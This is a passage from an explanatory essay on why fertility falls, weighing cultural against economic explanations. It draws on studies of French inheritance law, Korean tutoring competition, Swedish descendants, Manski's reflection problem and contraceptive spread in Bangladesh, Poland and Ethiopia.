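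To test this, the economists mapped the inheritance rules of 435 judicial districts and linked them to 20,332 women in 39 villages. They compared women who were still of childbearing age after 1793 with women who were already too old to have children, in places where the law changed the rules and places where it did not. Before the reform, women in single-heir areas had about 2.9 children who survived to age six, compared with 2.2 elsewhere. The gap closed among women whose whole childbearing period came after 1793. The estimated reduction due to the reform was 0.6 to 0.7 children in the working paper and 0.5 in the published article, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026).

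This is good evidence that incentives mattered, because the reform was sudden and unrelated to fertility policy. But the reform cannot explain the start of the decline, since births had been falling in parallel under both inheritance systems for decades before 1793. The economists mention secularization as an earlier force. Religious differences between the areas do not seem to explain the result either. Once civil marriage existed, marriages during Lent and Advent, when the Church did not perform them, were about equally common in both kinds of area.

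The two explanations could also depend on each other. A farmer with a new reason to avoid a third child still had to be willing to practise withdrawal. If so, the inheritance reform should have reduced births most where the Church had already lost authority, which would be worth testing.

### Devout countries with low fertility

Modern Poland fits the secularization account poorly. Its fertility rate fell from about two in 1990 to just over 1.2 in 2003, while nearly half of Polish Catholics still went to Mass on Sundays. The rate has since fallen to about 1.1, well below that of far more secular France. Malta, where divorce was illegal until 2011, has a similarly low rate.

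One reply is that Catholics can attend Mass and ignore the Church's teaching on contraception, as most in rich countries have done since the 1960s. This is plausible, but the argument is circular if the only evidence for it is the low birth rate. Secularization may also matter more for the origin of small families than for their spread. The first couples to limit births had to defy the Church, whereas a Polish couple in 2000 could copy devout neighbours with one child.

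Iran's fertility rate fell faster still, from more than six children per woman in the mid-1980s to about two by 2000, under a government run by clerics. Births had already started to fall when the state revived its family planning programme in 1989, with the approval of religious leaders. Most Islamic jurists had long permitted withdrawal. Iranians could therefore use contraception to have fewer children without rejecting religious authority. Schooling for girls and lower child mortality probably explain much of the decline.

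Since about 2012 Iran's leaders have called for larger families and restricted access to contraception, yet fertility is still far below replacement level. Religious approval may have made the decline easier, but later religious opposition has not reversed it.

### The Pope's visit to Brazil

If religious authority affects births, a renewed appeal from a religious leader should raise them. The economists Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul tested this in *Persuasion* (2017), a study of Pope John Paul II's visit to Brazil in October 1991, when he spoke against contraception. A large health survey happened to be under way in the north-east, so Bassi and Rasul could compare women interviewed shortly before the visit with women interviewed during and after it.

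After the visit, the share of women who intended to use contraception was more than 40 per cent lower, and unprotected sex was about 30 per cent more frequent. The extra births nine months later equalled 1.6 per cent of that birth cohort. Brazilians already knew the Church's position, so the visit probably worked through persuasion rather than new information.

The effect was short-lived. Women had some births earlier than they otherwise would have, but not more children in total. A few speeches are a weak test of an institution that once influenced people throughout their lives, so a lasting effect would have been surprising. Still, the study shows directly that religious persuasion can change contraceptive behaviour, which the French data can only suggest.

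### The second demographic transition

Ron Lesthaeghe, who had compared the Belgian villages, extended the argument to postwar Europe in 1986 with another demographer, Dirk van de Kaa. They proposed that a "second demographic transition" had begun in the 1960s. Couples in the first transition had fewer children so that they could do more for each one, whereas adults in the second gave more weight to their own independence and self-fulfilment. They married later or lived together without marrying, divorced more often and put off having children, and fertility stayed below replacement.

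Lesthaeghe and van de Kaa attribute these changes to rising security and to a declining willingness to let churches and other institutions dictate private life. Their explanation requires a change in what people want, whereas in France permission to use birth control may have been enough to lower fertility. A couple who delay a first child to travel, for example, may have no religious objection to overcome.

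Critics have questioned whether this is a separate transition. Robert Cliquet argued in 1991 that many of the trends had begun before the 1960s and continued the earlier decline. David Coleman went further in 2004, describing them mostly as changes in living arrangements that were strongest in north-western Europe. South Korea has the lowest fertility of any large country but few births outside marriage, so very low fertility does not require all of these trends.

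Lesthaeghe and van de Kaa's theory also had trouble predicting which European countries would have the lowest fertility. In 2010 the fertility rate was close to two in France, Sweden and Norway, where cohabitation and secular attitudes were common, and about 1.4 in Italy and Spain, where both were less common. In 2000 the demographer Peter McDonald had offered a different explanation, arguing that many women will avoid having children where they have good access to education and jobs but still do most of the work at home. Nordic fertility has fallen considerably since 2010, so the contrast is now weaker evidence against the theory, but McDonald's argument is still a good reason not to treat low fertility as a direct measure of individualism.

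Surveys find that people with more secular and individualistic values tend to have children later. But parenthood also changes people's values, and Lesthaeghe and Guy Moors found evidence of influence in both directions. A survey that interviews people only once can't separate the two effects. Researchers need to know what people valued before they had children, and even then, a young woman who expects a demanding career may already have adopted the values that suit it.

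## Competition for status and the number of children

Explanations of low fertility that refer to status often conflate a change in what people value with a change in how they gain respect. A woman who puts off children for a career may value careers more than her grandmother did. Or she may want the respect of people around her, as her grandmother did, but live in a place where earning it requires a career.

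According to the first claim, the desire for status is an evolved drive that stays the same, and culture only determines what earns status, such as cattle in one society, many sons in another and a university degree in a third. Fertility falls when people begin to earn status in ways that compete with children for money and time. According to the second claim, culture changes the goal itself, so that people come to value status, careers or consumption above children.

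| Situation | A fixed drive with a new currency predicts | A changed value predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Status becomes cheaper, or depends less on schooling | Births recover fairly soon | Births stay low until people learn other values |
| Richer and poorer couples compete for the same kind of status | Richer couples have more children, because they can afford both | Richer couples may have as few children as poorer ones, or fewer |
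| A family moves to a place where other things earn status | Family size adjusts to the new place | The old family size persists for some time |

These predictions are rough. For example, parents may be slow to notice that something else now earns status, and their behaviour would then look like a lasting change in values. The earnings that richer women give up to raise a child could also hide the effect of income.

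### How competition for rank can reduce births

Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper (2016), in *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility*, developed a mathematical model that fits the first claim. Parents in the model can invest in a child's embodied capital, which means health, strength and skills, and in the child's social status, which means rank relative to other people. The reasoning runs as follows:

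1. Parents care about how their children rank, as well as how healthy and skilled they are.
2. Money and time spent on a child's rank are not available for raising another child.
3. When one family spends more, other families must also spend more to keep their place.
4. Inequality widens the gap between high and low rank, so parents gain more by moving a child up.

These steps can be illustrated with two families and invented numbers, in an example much simpler than the model itself. Each family has 12 units to spend on its children. It can have six children and spend 2 units on each, or four children and spend 3 on each. There are four good jobs, which go to the children whose parents spent most on them. If both families spend the same per child, each gets two good jobs. Parents want the highest total status for their children. In a fairly equal society, a good job brings 16 points of status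 and any other job brings 10. In an unequal society, the figures are 24 and 6.

| Choice | Equal society | Unequal society |
|---|---|---|
| Both families have six children | 72 points each | 72 points each |
| One family has four and the other has six | 64 for the smaller family, 60 for the larger | 96 for the smaller family, 36 for the larger |
| Both families have four children | 52 points each | 60 points each |

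In the equal society, a family does better with six children whatever the other family does. In the unequal society it always does better with four, so both families have four. Each still gets two good jobs, as it would have if both had had six children, so each has given up two children without gaining any rank. Both would prefer to return to six, but either could gain by breaking an agreement to do so. Having four children becomes the better choice once a good job brings more than twice the status of another job.

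Shenk and colleagues found that conditions like those in a demographic transition increased investment in both embodied capital and status and substantially reduced fertility, especially when inequality was high and competition was intense. This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it caused any actual decline. Many farming societies were very unequal yet had high fertility, probably because inequality lowers fertility only when parents can raise their children's status by investing in them. If the four good jobs in the example went to the sons of four noble families, neither of the two families would gain anything by having fewer children.

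Hooper became interested in the subject while working with the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Clark (2016) reports in *Conspicuous consumption may drive fertility down* that families in remote villages have eight or nine children, those in villages near town have five or six, and those in town have three or four. Hooper noticed that people spent their first wages on things like expensive wristwatches, or a nylon backpack for a child who could have carried a traditional woven bag to school. He thinks an "ingrained desire for social standing" may be misfiring in a world with huge communities and countless goods that signal status.

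The purchases illustrate how people can pursue a long-standing desire for status in a new way, but they are weak evidence that status competition reduced family size. Families near town can also get schooling, paid work and contraception more easily, and those who wanted fewer children may have been more likely to move there.

### Wealth and education in rural Poland

A study of rural Poland provides better data on how wealth and status affect births during a transition. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015) surveyed women aged 18 to 91 in 21 villages and one town in 2009 and 2010, and analysed data on 1,972 of them in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*. Most lived in households that did some farming, but only about 4 per cent of households lived from farming alone. Completed fertility averaged 3.8 children per woman, compared with a Polish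 fertility rate of 1.38 in 2010.

The researchers treated wealth as resources and status as access to resources, and used two measures of each. The last column shows how the number of children changed when a woman scored one standard deviation above her community's average.

| Measure | Main components | Difference in number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Educational capital (status) | Schooling of the woman and her parents, and her parents' paid work | 7 per cent fewer |
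| Market integration (status) | Household members' occupations and work histories | 5 per cent fewer |
| Farming wealth | Land, cattle and machinery | 5 per cent more |
| Non-farming wealth | Rooms, car, computer, internet and income | 3 per cent more |

The last of these differences could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed the effect to vary between communities. Women with the most educational capital had about 35 per cent fewer children than those with the least, but this difference also varied by community. An increase of one standard deviation in educational capital went with 20 per cent fewer children in one community and 13 per cent more in another.

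Among women with little educational capital, those with more non-farming wealth had more children, as in most farming societies, but among women with a lot of educational capital, the wealthier had fewer. The contrast was strongest where many people still farmed, which suggests that two ways of earning status existed side by side. The pattern also fits the second claim fairly well, because the wealthy, educated women could have afforded more children but may have compared their children with those of other educated families and felt that each child needed more.

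The study found no sign that educated women had small families to become rich. Women in the top quarter for educational capital were no wealthier than the others. They did not start having children significantly later, but they stopped sooner. Colleran and colleagues attribute this to changing preferences, and possibly to the demands of work later in life. But the study did not measure how the women's children fared, so it can't rule out that smaller families gave the children a higher rank, which is the benefit that matters in the model of Shenk and colleagues.

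The results on inequality fit that model less well. Fertility was lower in communities where non-farming wealth was more equal, with a correlation of 0.65 between inequality and the average number of children. Shenk and colleagues would predict the opposite. The test is not decisive, because it covers only 22 communities, the more equal communities were also wealthier, and small families may themselves reduce inequality. Colleran and colleagues also mention the view that people increasingly compete for status within their own social stratum. If so, competition might be fiercest among near-equals, who can overtake one another with a little extra spending. This is plausible, but a theory in which both inequality and equality intensify competition is hard to test.

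### Tutoring in South Korea

The most detailed estimate of how status competition affects births comes from South Korea. About three-quarters of Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, many of them at cram schools called hagwons, which some teenagers attend until midnight. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) calculate that families spend 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education. The poorest fifth of families spend 8.4 per cent of their income on private lessons, compared with 5.1 per cent for the richest fifth.

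A status externality is the harm that one family's pursuit of status does to others. If a neighbour's daughter starts extra mathematics lessons, your daughter falls behind her without having learned any less. To find out whether parents respond to one another's spending, the economists used curfews that closed hagwons at 10 or 11 p.m., which regions introduced in different years. The curfews mainly affected richer families, whose children were much more likely to be at a hagwon that late.

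Poorer families also spent less on tutoring after the curfews, although few of their children had attended late classes. When the richest 15 per cent cut their spending on tutoring by a tenth, families with below-average incomes reduced the share of their household expenditure that went on it by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6 per cent. This is good evidence that tutoring decisions affect other families, but the estimate becomes too imprecise to rule out chance when the economists allow for changes common to all regions in each year. Poorer families could also have spent less because weaker demand made lessons cheaper, rather than out of concern for status.

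The economists then built this concern into a model of how couples choose their number of children. The satisfaction parents get from their children is

φ(n)·log(h − χ·H)

where n is the number of children, h is the human capital (skills and earning power) of each of their own children, and H is a benchmark based on the human capital of all children. χ measures how much parents care about the comparison. φ(n) rises with each child, but by less each time.

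Suppose h and H are both 10. If parents don't compare, χ is 0 and raising h to 11 increases the logarithm by about 0.10. If χ is 0.5, the same change increases it by 0.18. Comparison therefore makes tutoring almost twice as rewarding. It also makes another child less rewarding, because φ(n) now multiplies 1.61 (the logarithm of 5) instead of 2.30 (the logarithm of 10). This reduction is largest for the poor. A couple who could only raise a child's human capital to 6 would get log(1), which is 0, and would have no reason to have a child.

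In the full model, Kim and colleagues estimate that fertility would be 28 per cent higher if parents did not compare their children with others, and that childlessness in the poorest fifth would fall from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Richer couples in Korea have more children, with an average of 2.03 in the top fifth and 1.80 in the bottom fifth, whereas in most countries they have fewer. In the model, this pattern disappears when parents do not make the comparison. We would expect the Korean pattern if rich and poor wanted much the same things and only the rich could afford both status and children, so the Korean data support the fixed-drive claim better than the Polish data do.

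The 28 per cent figure is uncertain. The curfew study measured spending rather than births, because most parents of teenagers have finished having children, so the estimated effect on fertility depends on the model. The estimate was 15 per cent in one early version of the paper, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2022), and 16 per cent in another, *Status Externalities and Low Birth Rates in Korea*. The published article, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024), gives 28 per cent. All of these estimates suggest that comparison matters, but the effect could well be half as large as the published figure.

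The model also describes women born between 1970 and 1975, who had about 1.9 children on average in two-parent households. An increase of 28 per cent would bring that to 2.4. The model leaves out marriage, so it explains little about younger Koreans who remain childless because they never find a partner. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much tutoring has lowered today's fertility rate, which is under one child per woman.

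Kim and colleagues also simulated policies to reduce the competition. The combination that most benefited the current generation of parents was a 22 per cent tax on private education and a monthly allowance of $61 per child for 18 years. It raised fertility by 11 per cent and reduced education spending by 39 per cent. Later generations were worse off on average, because they had less education and produced less.

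In an alternative version, parents compete for a limited number of college places instead of caring directly about how their children compare with others. The results are similar overall, but taxing education has little effect on births. A government would therefore need to know why parents pay for tutoring before it could expect such a tax to affect births.

Korea may be an extreme case of a common pattern. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) apply the comparison argument to a broader set of countries. They suggest that social media increase the pressure to match other people's parenting by making it more visible, and that scarce places at selective colleges push parents to outspend one another.

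### Swedish families over four generations

Having few children and paying for their tutoring would still make evolutionary sense if the extra status eventually led to more descendants. A Swedish study followed families long enough to test whether it did.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. They also had data on the social position of each person's parents and how many children the parents had, so they could examine the effects of family size on children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

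Small families did improve the children's position. People whose parents had one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people whose parents had seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. These benefits were larger in families that already had a high position, perhaps because the state paid for basic schooling and only richer parents could add to it.

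Most of the benefits lasted to the great-grandchildren but grew weaker. The parents' number of children explained 2 per cent of the variation in their children's education and 0.3 per cent in their great-grandchildren's. Some of the difference may also reflect other characteristics of parents who had few children. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social position and the mother's age, among other things, but had no direct measure of the parents' ability or ambition.

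The higher position did not lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. The people born at the hospital had 1.7 children each on average, and those who had more children also had more descendants in later generations. The relationship was nearly linear, with no sign that very large families did worse.

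Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-run fitness by adding up the future children that each living descendant could expect to have, giving less weight to more distant descendants. The correlation between this estimate and a person's own number of children was 0.84. Some correlation is inevitable, since a person with no children has no descendants. But the advantage of large families did not shrink in later generations, which it should have done if small families had compensated through more successful children.

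This is strong evidence against the idea that people limit births to leave more descendants in the long run, at least in a rich and peaceful country. Orlov describes an argument that status might still lead to more descendants where disasters often kill many people, if high-status families are more likely to survive them. The Uppsala families had little need of that protection. However, the argument also supports the fixed-drive claim, because a drive could have evolved in dangerous conditions and persisted after they disappeared.

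The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, who helped develop the status model, had earlier proposed a version of the misfiring-drives explanation. In his version, people still balance family size against wealth and status, although nearly all children in rich countries now survive. The Swedish data fit this account well, but they would look much the same if people had learned to value their children's careers for some other reason.

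Even in modern societies, people with high status do not always have fewer children. In the Uppsala data, men from higher-status families had more children than other men, largely because fewer of them were childless. Similarly, Hopcroft (2022) reports that men with low incomes are more likely to be childless, whereas women with higher incomes tend to have fewer children. A theory in which people give up children to gain status therefore has to explain why successful men often have both. One likely reason is that women still bear more of the burden of combining status with children.

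### Where social learning comes in

Much of this is the standard economic choice between having more children and spending more on each. In the version of the Korean model with scarce college places, parents only need to want a place for their child and know that other families want one too. They don't need to care about status for its own sake.

People need social learning to find out what earns status. Nobody is born knowing that a nylon backpack is more impressive than a woven bag. For some goods, an economist could reply that parents are just learning about prices. Employers pay graduates more, so a degree is valuable even to someone who doesn't care what the neighbours think. But most of the backpack's value as a signal depends on other people's opinion. Tutoring probably has both kinds of value. It helps children get into good colleges, but Kim and colleagues note that the returns to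 private education in Korea are quite low by international standards.

Economic models usually take these opinions about what deserves status as given. They can explain why a couple has fewer children once their neighbours admire the parents of one doctor more than the parents of six farmers, but not why the neighbours hold that view. If Koreans began to admire large families as much as they admire good exam results, the first claim implies that births would rise even if wages, school fees and the desire for status stayed the same.

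Comparison with other parents can also affect births without anyone adopting a new value. The Korean model uses a single benchmark for the whole country, but parents probably compare their children mostly with those of friends, neighbours and people they follow online. Two couples with the same income and school fees could then have different numbers of children because they know different people. That would satisfy the main requirement of a cultural explanation, although the couples would be competing with others rather than copying them.

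The second claim depends much more on social learning. If people copy the ambitions of those they admire, as Richerson and Boyd argue, they may come to want a career more than children even where a career brings no extra respect. To distinguish this from competition, researchers could study births among young couples in the Korean regions that introduced hagwon curfews. If competition holds births back, these couples should have more children once the parents around them spend less on tutoring. If they have come to value careers above children, closing the hagwons an hour or two earlier should make little difference to how many children they have.

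## Separating cultural from economic causes

Researchers can seldom use a policy change, such as a curfew on cram schools, to separate cultural from economic causes. More often they have survey data showing that some women have fewer children than others, and must work out whether costs or other people's example explains the difference. This is hard because, as Colleran notes, cultural and behavioural-ecological models often make similar predictions.

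Women's education, the key predictor of falling fertility, is hard to classify as a cultural or economic cause because it exposes women to new ideas and also raises the income they lose if they stay at home with a baby. Education can even reduce births without changing what anyone wants, for example by making marriage less common. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, cite an estimate that the growing number of educated people explains half of the fall in China's marriage rates, partly because educated women rarely marry less educated men.

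Evidence that parents copy their neighbours does not rule out an economic cause, because copying can be an easy way to find the best economic choice. When the first factory opens near a village, for example, parents may wait to see whether a neighbour's two educated children get good jobs before they limit their own families.

### The reflection problem

People in the same village also tend to have families of similar size for reasons other than copying. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski gave the name "reflection problem" to the difficulty of telling copying apart from these other reasons. Similarly, someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but does not know how mirrors work, cannot tell which one causes the other's movements.

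A woman might have two children because her neighbours have two. She might also have two because her neighbours are well educated and tell her about careers, however many children they have. Or the village might have a good school and no farm work for children, which gives every family the same reason to stop at two.

A simple version of Manski's argument shows why a survey cannot separate these. Let y be a woman's number of children and e her years of schooling, and let Y and E be the village averages of each:

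y = a + b·Y + c·e + d·E

Here b is the effect of the neighbours' family size and c is the effect of her own schooling. The effect of living among educated people, including any advantages of the village that go with education, is d. Averaging this equation over the village and substituting the result for Y gives

y = a/(1 − b) + c·e + ((d + b·c)/(1 − b))·E

A survey can estimate how family size varies with a woman's own schooling and with her village's average schooling, but it cannot separate the effect of copying other women's family size from the direct effect of living in a more educated village. Suppose each additional year of either kind of schooling is associated with 0.2 fewer children, holding the other constant. This could happen if village schooling had no direct effect, but women had half a child fewer for each one-child drop in the village's average family size. The same estimates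 would result if nobody copied, but more educated villages had better jobs, which reduced family size by 0.2 children for each year of average schooling.

Separating cultural from economic causes matters because copying amplifies the effects of other changes. If each woman has 0.5 fewer births when the average among other women falls by one, a new school that directly lowers births by 0.1 per woman will eventually lower them by 0.2, because each woman also responds to the others. If women don't copy each other, the effect stays at 0.1.

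A larger sample does not by itself separate cultural from economic causes. *The Dominant Role of Community Influences over Individual Contraceptive Choices in Pakistan* uses interviews with 15,068 women, but they all come from one survey in 2017–18, so it is hard to tell whether women copied their neighbours or shared access to the same clinics. Researchers can distinguish these explanations better when they know who changed first, or when something changes the behaviour of a woman's neighbours without affecting her own circumstances.

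### Three explanations compared in Bangladesh

The strongest result against the cultural accounts comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Over 40 years, fertility there fell by more than 3.5 children per woman and mortality by 50 to 70 per cent, according to a project summary on Grantome. *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models* (Shenk, Towner and colleagues, 2013) tested three explanations for the fertility decline against one another, based on risk and mortality, economics and investment, and cultural transmission. The researchers interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years, according to Phys.org's *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics* (2013). Medical News Today reports that they sorted 64 factors related to family size under the three explanations. Cultural transmission covered views on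 the value of children, the ideal family size and contraception.

Researchers who compare models in this way usually score each one on how closely it fits the data, with a deduction for every extra variable. They then convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. A model with a weight of 0.9 has far more support than the others, but the weight depends on which models the researchers compared and which variables they had.

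The economic models explained fertility best, whether the researchers counted all births or only surviving children. Counting surviving children matters because parents who lose fewer children need fewer births to reach the same family size. If this alone explained the differences in births, the number of surviving children would have varied much less. Shenk and her colleagues also found important synergies between the models, so they did not conclude that economic causes alone explained fertility.

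The comparison probably underestimates cultural transmission, because norms are difficult to measure. A woman can report her income and years of schooling fairly accurately, but she may not know how her neighbours would react if she stopped at two children. When two causes are correlated, the estimated effect of the better-measured one tends to include some of the other's effect. Suppose that costs and norms affect births equally and have a correlation of 0.5. If researchers measure costs perfectly but half the variation in their measure of norms is noise, costs will look about twice as important as norms.

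Education also makes cultural and economic causes hard to separate. Shenk treats higher educational attainment as part of economic development, but anything girls learn at school about how other people live would also add to education's apparent effect. According to the Phys.org article, women who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children, but these women had also left their villages and acquired new neighbours.

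A comparison between women can also explain why some have more children than others without necessarily explaining why the average fell. If radio programmes or visiting health workers persuaded every woman in Matlab to have one child fewer, the differences between women would stay the same, and no model of those differences would detect the change. Persuasion of this kind may partly explain the decline in Bangladesh as a whole. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* reports that the national fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1975 to 3.3 in 1999–2000 despite limited early development, and attributes most of the decline to the family planning programme.

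### Educated neighbours in Poland

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) argue in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* that studies of individual characteristics are bound to miss much of the cultural process, because norms belong to communities. They used the survey of 22 rural Polish communities that later provided the data on wealth and status. The communities were close together, almost entirely Catholic and at similar levels of economic development, so differences between them were less likely to reflect jobs or religion.

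A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had 13 per cent fewer children. Women had 18 per cent fewer children in communities where average education was one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for the community's wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. The model predicted 1.64 children per woman in the most educated community and 3.25 in the least educated.

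These figures make the neighbours' influence look larger than it is. The researchers measured a woman's education relative to her community, so a woman whose education was average for the most educated community had more schooling than one whose education was average for the least educated. Some of the 18 per cent would therefore appear even if neighbours had no influence.

Colleran and colleagues also analysed the 1,667 women without tertiary education separately. These women had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university, which is closer to the evidence required to support the cultural account. However, the group ranged from women with little schooling to women who had just missed university, and those in the more educated places may have had more schooling themselves.

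The researchers expected a purely economic process to produce two other patterns, and found neither. If educated parents were competing to invest in their children, living among other educated people should have reduced their fertility more than it reduced that of other parents, but it did not. Family sizes were also more alike in educated communities, even where women's own education varied widely. A conformist norm would explain this similarity well, but so might a good local school that made investment in children worthwhile for every family.

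Data on the women's social contacts only partly supported the cultural account. Contacts were about 12 per cent more educated for each standard deviation increase in community education, even after adjusting for the woman's own education. Cultural models also predict a smaller share of relatives and a larger share of peers among contacts, but neither change appeared. The survey may have missed such changes because women named only about three contacts on average. Stulp and Barrett (2021), in *Do Data from Large Personal Networks Support Cultural Evolutionary Ideas about Kin*, suggest that such small networks may not be representative.

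Stulp and Barrett asked 706 Dutch women about 25 contacts each, including which ones they could ask for practical help and which they could talk to about having children. Women could ask 54 per cent of their blood relatives for help with childcare, compared with 37 per cent of their friends. But they could talk about having children with 41 per cent of friends and only 26 per cent of relatives. Parents put slightly more pressure on them to have children than non-relatives did. In the Netherlands, at least, the evidence that relatives reduce the burden of raising a child seems clearer than the evidence that they encourage having one. The study did not follow the women to see how many children they had.

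### Sisters, friends and contraception

The Polish survey also recorded which methods of contraception the women, their female relatives and up to five female contacts had ever used. In *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, Colleran and Mace (2015) found that other people's behaviour predicted a woman's contraceptive use better than any of her own characteristics. The odds that a woman had used contraception were 88 per cent higher if a sister had, and rose with the number of users among her contacts.

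Sisters grow up in the same household, and a woman who wants few children may prefer friends who want the same. The survey recorded only whether people had ever used a contraceptive method, so it could not show who had started first. The link between a woman's contraceptive use and her sisters' could therefore reflect copying in either direction, or no copying.

Women with more religious neighbours were less likely to have used artificial methods such as the pill, which the Catholic Church discourages, but no less likely to have used some form of contraception. Women with more educated neighbours were more likely to have used contraception in general, but no more likely to have used artificial methods. The cost of raising a child does not easily explain the effect of religious neighbours, because it gives couples a reason to avoid births by any method that works. The result suggests that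 local norms influenced how women limited births, but it is much weaker evidence about how many children they wanted.

Family size differed little between women who had used contraception and those who had not. Among women aged 45 and over, users averaged 3.6 children and non-users 4.0. Users of artificial methods did not have significantly fewer children than other women. A social network could therefore strongly affect contraceptive use but only slightly affect fertility.

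### First users in rural Ethiopia

Researchers need dates to tell whether a woman's friends started using contraception before she did. Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, collected them in four villages where fewer than one woman in five used modern contraception. They asked 943 women when they had first used it, and asked the women and their husbands to name up to five close friends of the same sex. For each year from 1995, they checked whether a woman was more likely to start if more of her friends, or more of the wives of her husband's friends, had started by the year before.

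The researchers asked about friends in general, rather than people the women discussed contraception with. A woman who has already decided to use contraception may look for someone who can tell her about it, and in survey data this could easily look like imitation. They also measured how far each woman lived from the nearest user of contraception, and tested whether popular, educated or wealthy friends had more influence.

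Friends and neighbours made little difference to when and where women first used contraception. The number of children a woman already had, her education and a religious norm explained this much better. Shared circumstances usually make copying look stronger than it is, so they cannot easily explain such a small effect. But many women may have had no friends who used contraception, since use was rare and women named fewer than three friends on average. Half of these friends lived in the same compound, and most were relatives by marriage, who may have been slow to bring in new ideas.

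The result does not show that the causes were purely economic either, since the religious norm is itself cultural. *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* also suggests that education may have mattered because people learn from others at school. According to *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, contraception did not improve child survival in this population. The first users may have wanted time to recover between pregnancies, a motive that neither a small-family norm nor investment in fewer children would explain.

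### Groups that live under the same conditions

Another approach is to compare social groups within the same village. The economists Kaivan Munshi and Jacques Myaux did this in *Social Norms and the Fertility Transition* (2006), also using data from Matlab. Hindus and Muslims there often live in the same villages and have access to the same family planning services, but they rarely mix socially. A woman became more likely to use contraception when it became more common in her own religious group in her village, but not when it became more common in the other group.

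Changes that affected the whole village, such as a new clinic or a poor harvest, do not easily explain why contraceptive use rose among Hindus or Muslims independently of the other group. The two groups may have had different jobs or amounts of land, but a fixed difference would not produce this pattern. An economic explanation would need separate changes in each group's circumstances, village by village. That could have happened in some places, but copying or social approval within each group is a simpler explanation.

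Shenk and colleagues found economic models most convincing in the same area. The two results are compatible because one concerns changes in contraception over time and the other differences in how many children women have in total. A norm could determine when a group starts to accept family planning, while income and schooling determine which of its members have two children and which have four.

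Evidence from China addresses the reflection problem even more directly. In the 1970s the government pressed the Han majority to have fewer children but exempted ethnic minorities. Gobbi and colleagues cite a study which found that births also fell among minorities culturally close to the Han. Because the policy had changed how many children the Han had, the minorities cannot have caused the change they appeared to copy. The remaining economic explanation is that smaller Han families spent more on each child, and minority parents had to keep up.

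Children of immigrants offer a related comparison, because they live in one economy but may have inherited norms from another. Among American women with immigrant parents, those whose parents came from high-fertility countries had about 0.4 more children. The review by Gobbi and colleagues places this estimate beside the effects of economic changes:

| Change or difference | Effect on births |
|---|---|
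| Large expansion of schooling in nineteenth-century Prussia, or higher returns to schooling in the United States in the 1910s | About 20 per cent fewer |
| Free primary education in sub-Saharan Africa in recent decades | 0.1 fewer children |
| Wider old-age pensions in Namibia and Brazil in the 1990s | 1 to 1.3 fewer children |
| Higher fertility in the parents' country of origin, for women born in the United States | 0.4 more children |

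Pensions reduce births because parents need fewer children to support them in old age. This effect is clearly economic and is larger than most estimates of cultural influence. But the estimates for schooling show how much the response to an economic change can vary between societies.

### Family institutions and very low fertility

Gobbi and colleagues find the same inconsistency in country-level data. Economic and health conditions are good predictors of which countries have low fertility, but very poor predictors of how much each country's fertility has fallen. The table gives the percentage of variation that each condition explains on its own.

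| Condition | Fertility in different countries, 2010 | Change within countries, 1960–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 60 | 1 |
| Income per person | 61 | 7 |
| Child mortality | 78 | 6 |
| Maternal mortality | 67 | 7 (from 1985) |

The weak association between changes in income and changes in fertility does not show that culture was responsible. Differences in initial fertility and in how quickly parents respond could weaken the association even if every decline had an economic cause. Europe, for example, became much richer after 1960, but its fertility was already low and could not fall much further. The comparison of Nigeria with Ethiopia is stronger evidence for a cultural cause, because fertility has fallen faster in Ethiopia although incomes are lower there.

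The economists explain the varied responses with a model in which a couple's preferred number of children is 1/c, where c is the net cost of a child. Institutions, norms and health conditions impose a floor and a ceiling on that choice. For illustration, they set the floor at five children in Africa today and four in historical Europe. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the preferred number falls from five to four. European couples then have four children, but African couples continue to have five until the floor falls.

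For today's low-fertility societies, the assumed ceiling on average fertility is two children in Europe and one in East Asia. If c is 0.8, Europeans have 1.25 children on average and East Asians have one. A subsidy that reduced c to 0.5 would raise the European average to two but leave the East Asian average at one. Individual couples can exceed the ceiling, which is low in East Asia partly because many people do not find a partner and few have children outside marriage.

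The model usefully combines the two kinds of cause, but it can fit almost any history if researchers choose the floor and ceiling after seeing the birth rates. It therefore needs independent evidence on what sets the floor and ceiling. The economists emphasize polygamy and inheritance customs as influences on the floor. In sub-Saharan Africa, women from ethnic groups in which a single heir traditionally inherits have about one more child than women from neighbouring groups. In Namibia, a 2008 reform that gave widows better inheritance rights reduced the annual birth rate by 24 per cent.

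These customs are partly cultural and partly economic. People inherit them from earlier generations, but a widow who needs a son to support her is responding to an incentive. This may explain why programmes that offered women business training and land titles increased fertility in several African countries, even though higher earnings should increase the income women give up to spend time with children. Where family law rewards women for having many children, a woman with more money and influence may use both to have the family she wants.

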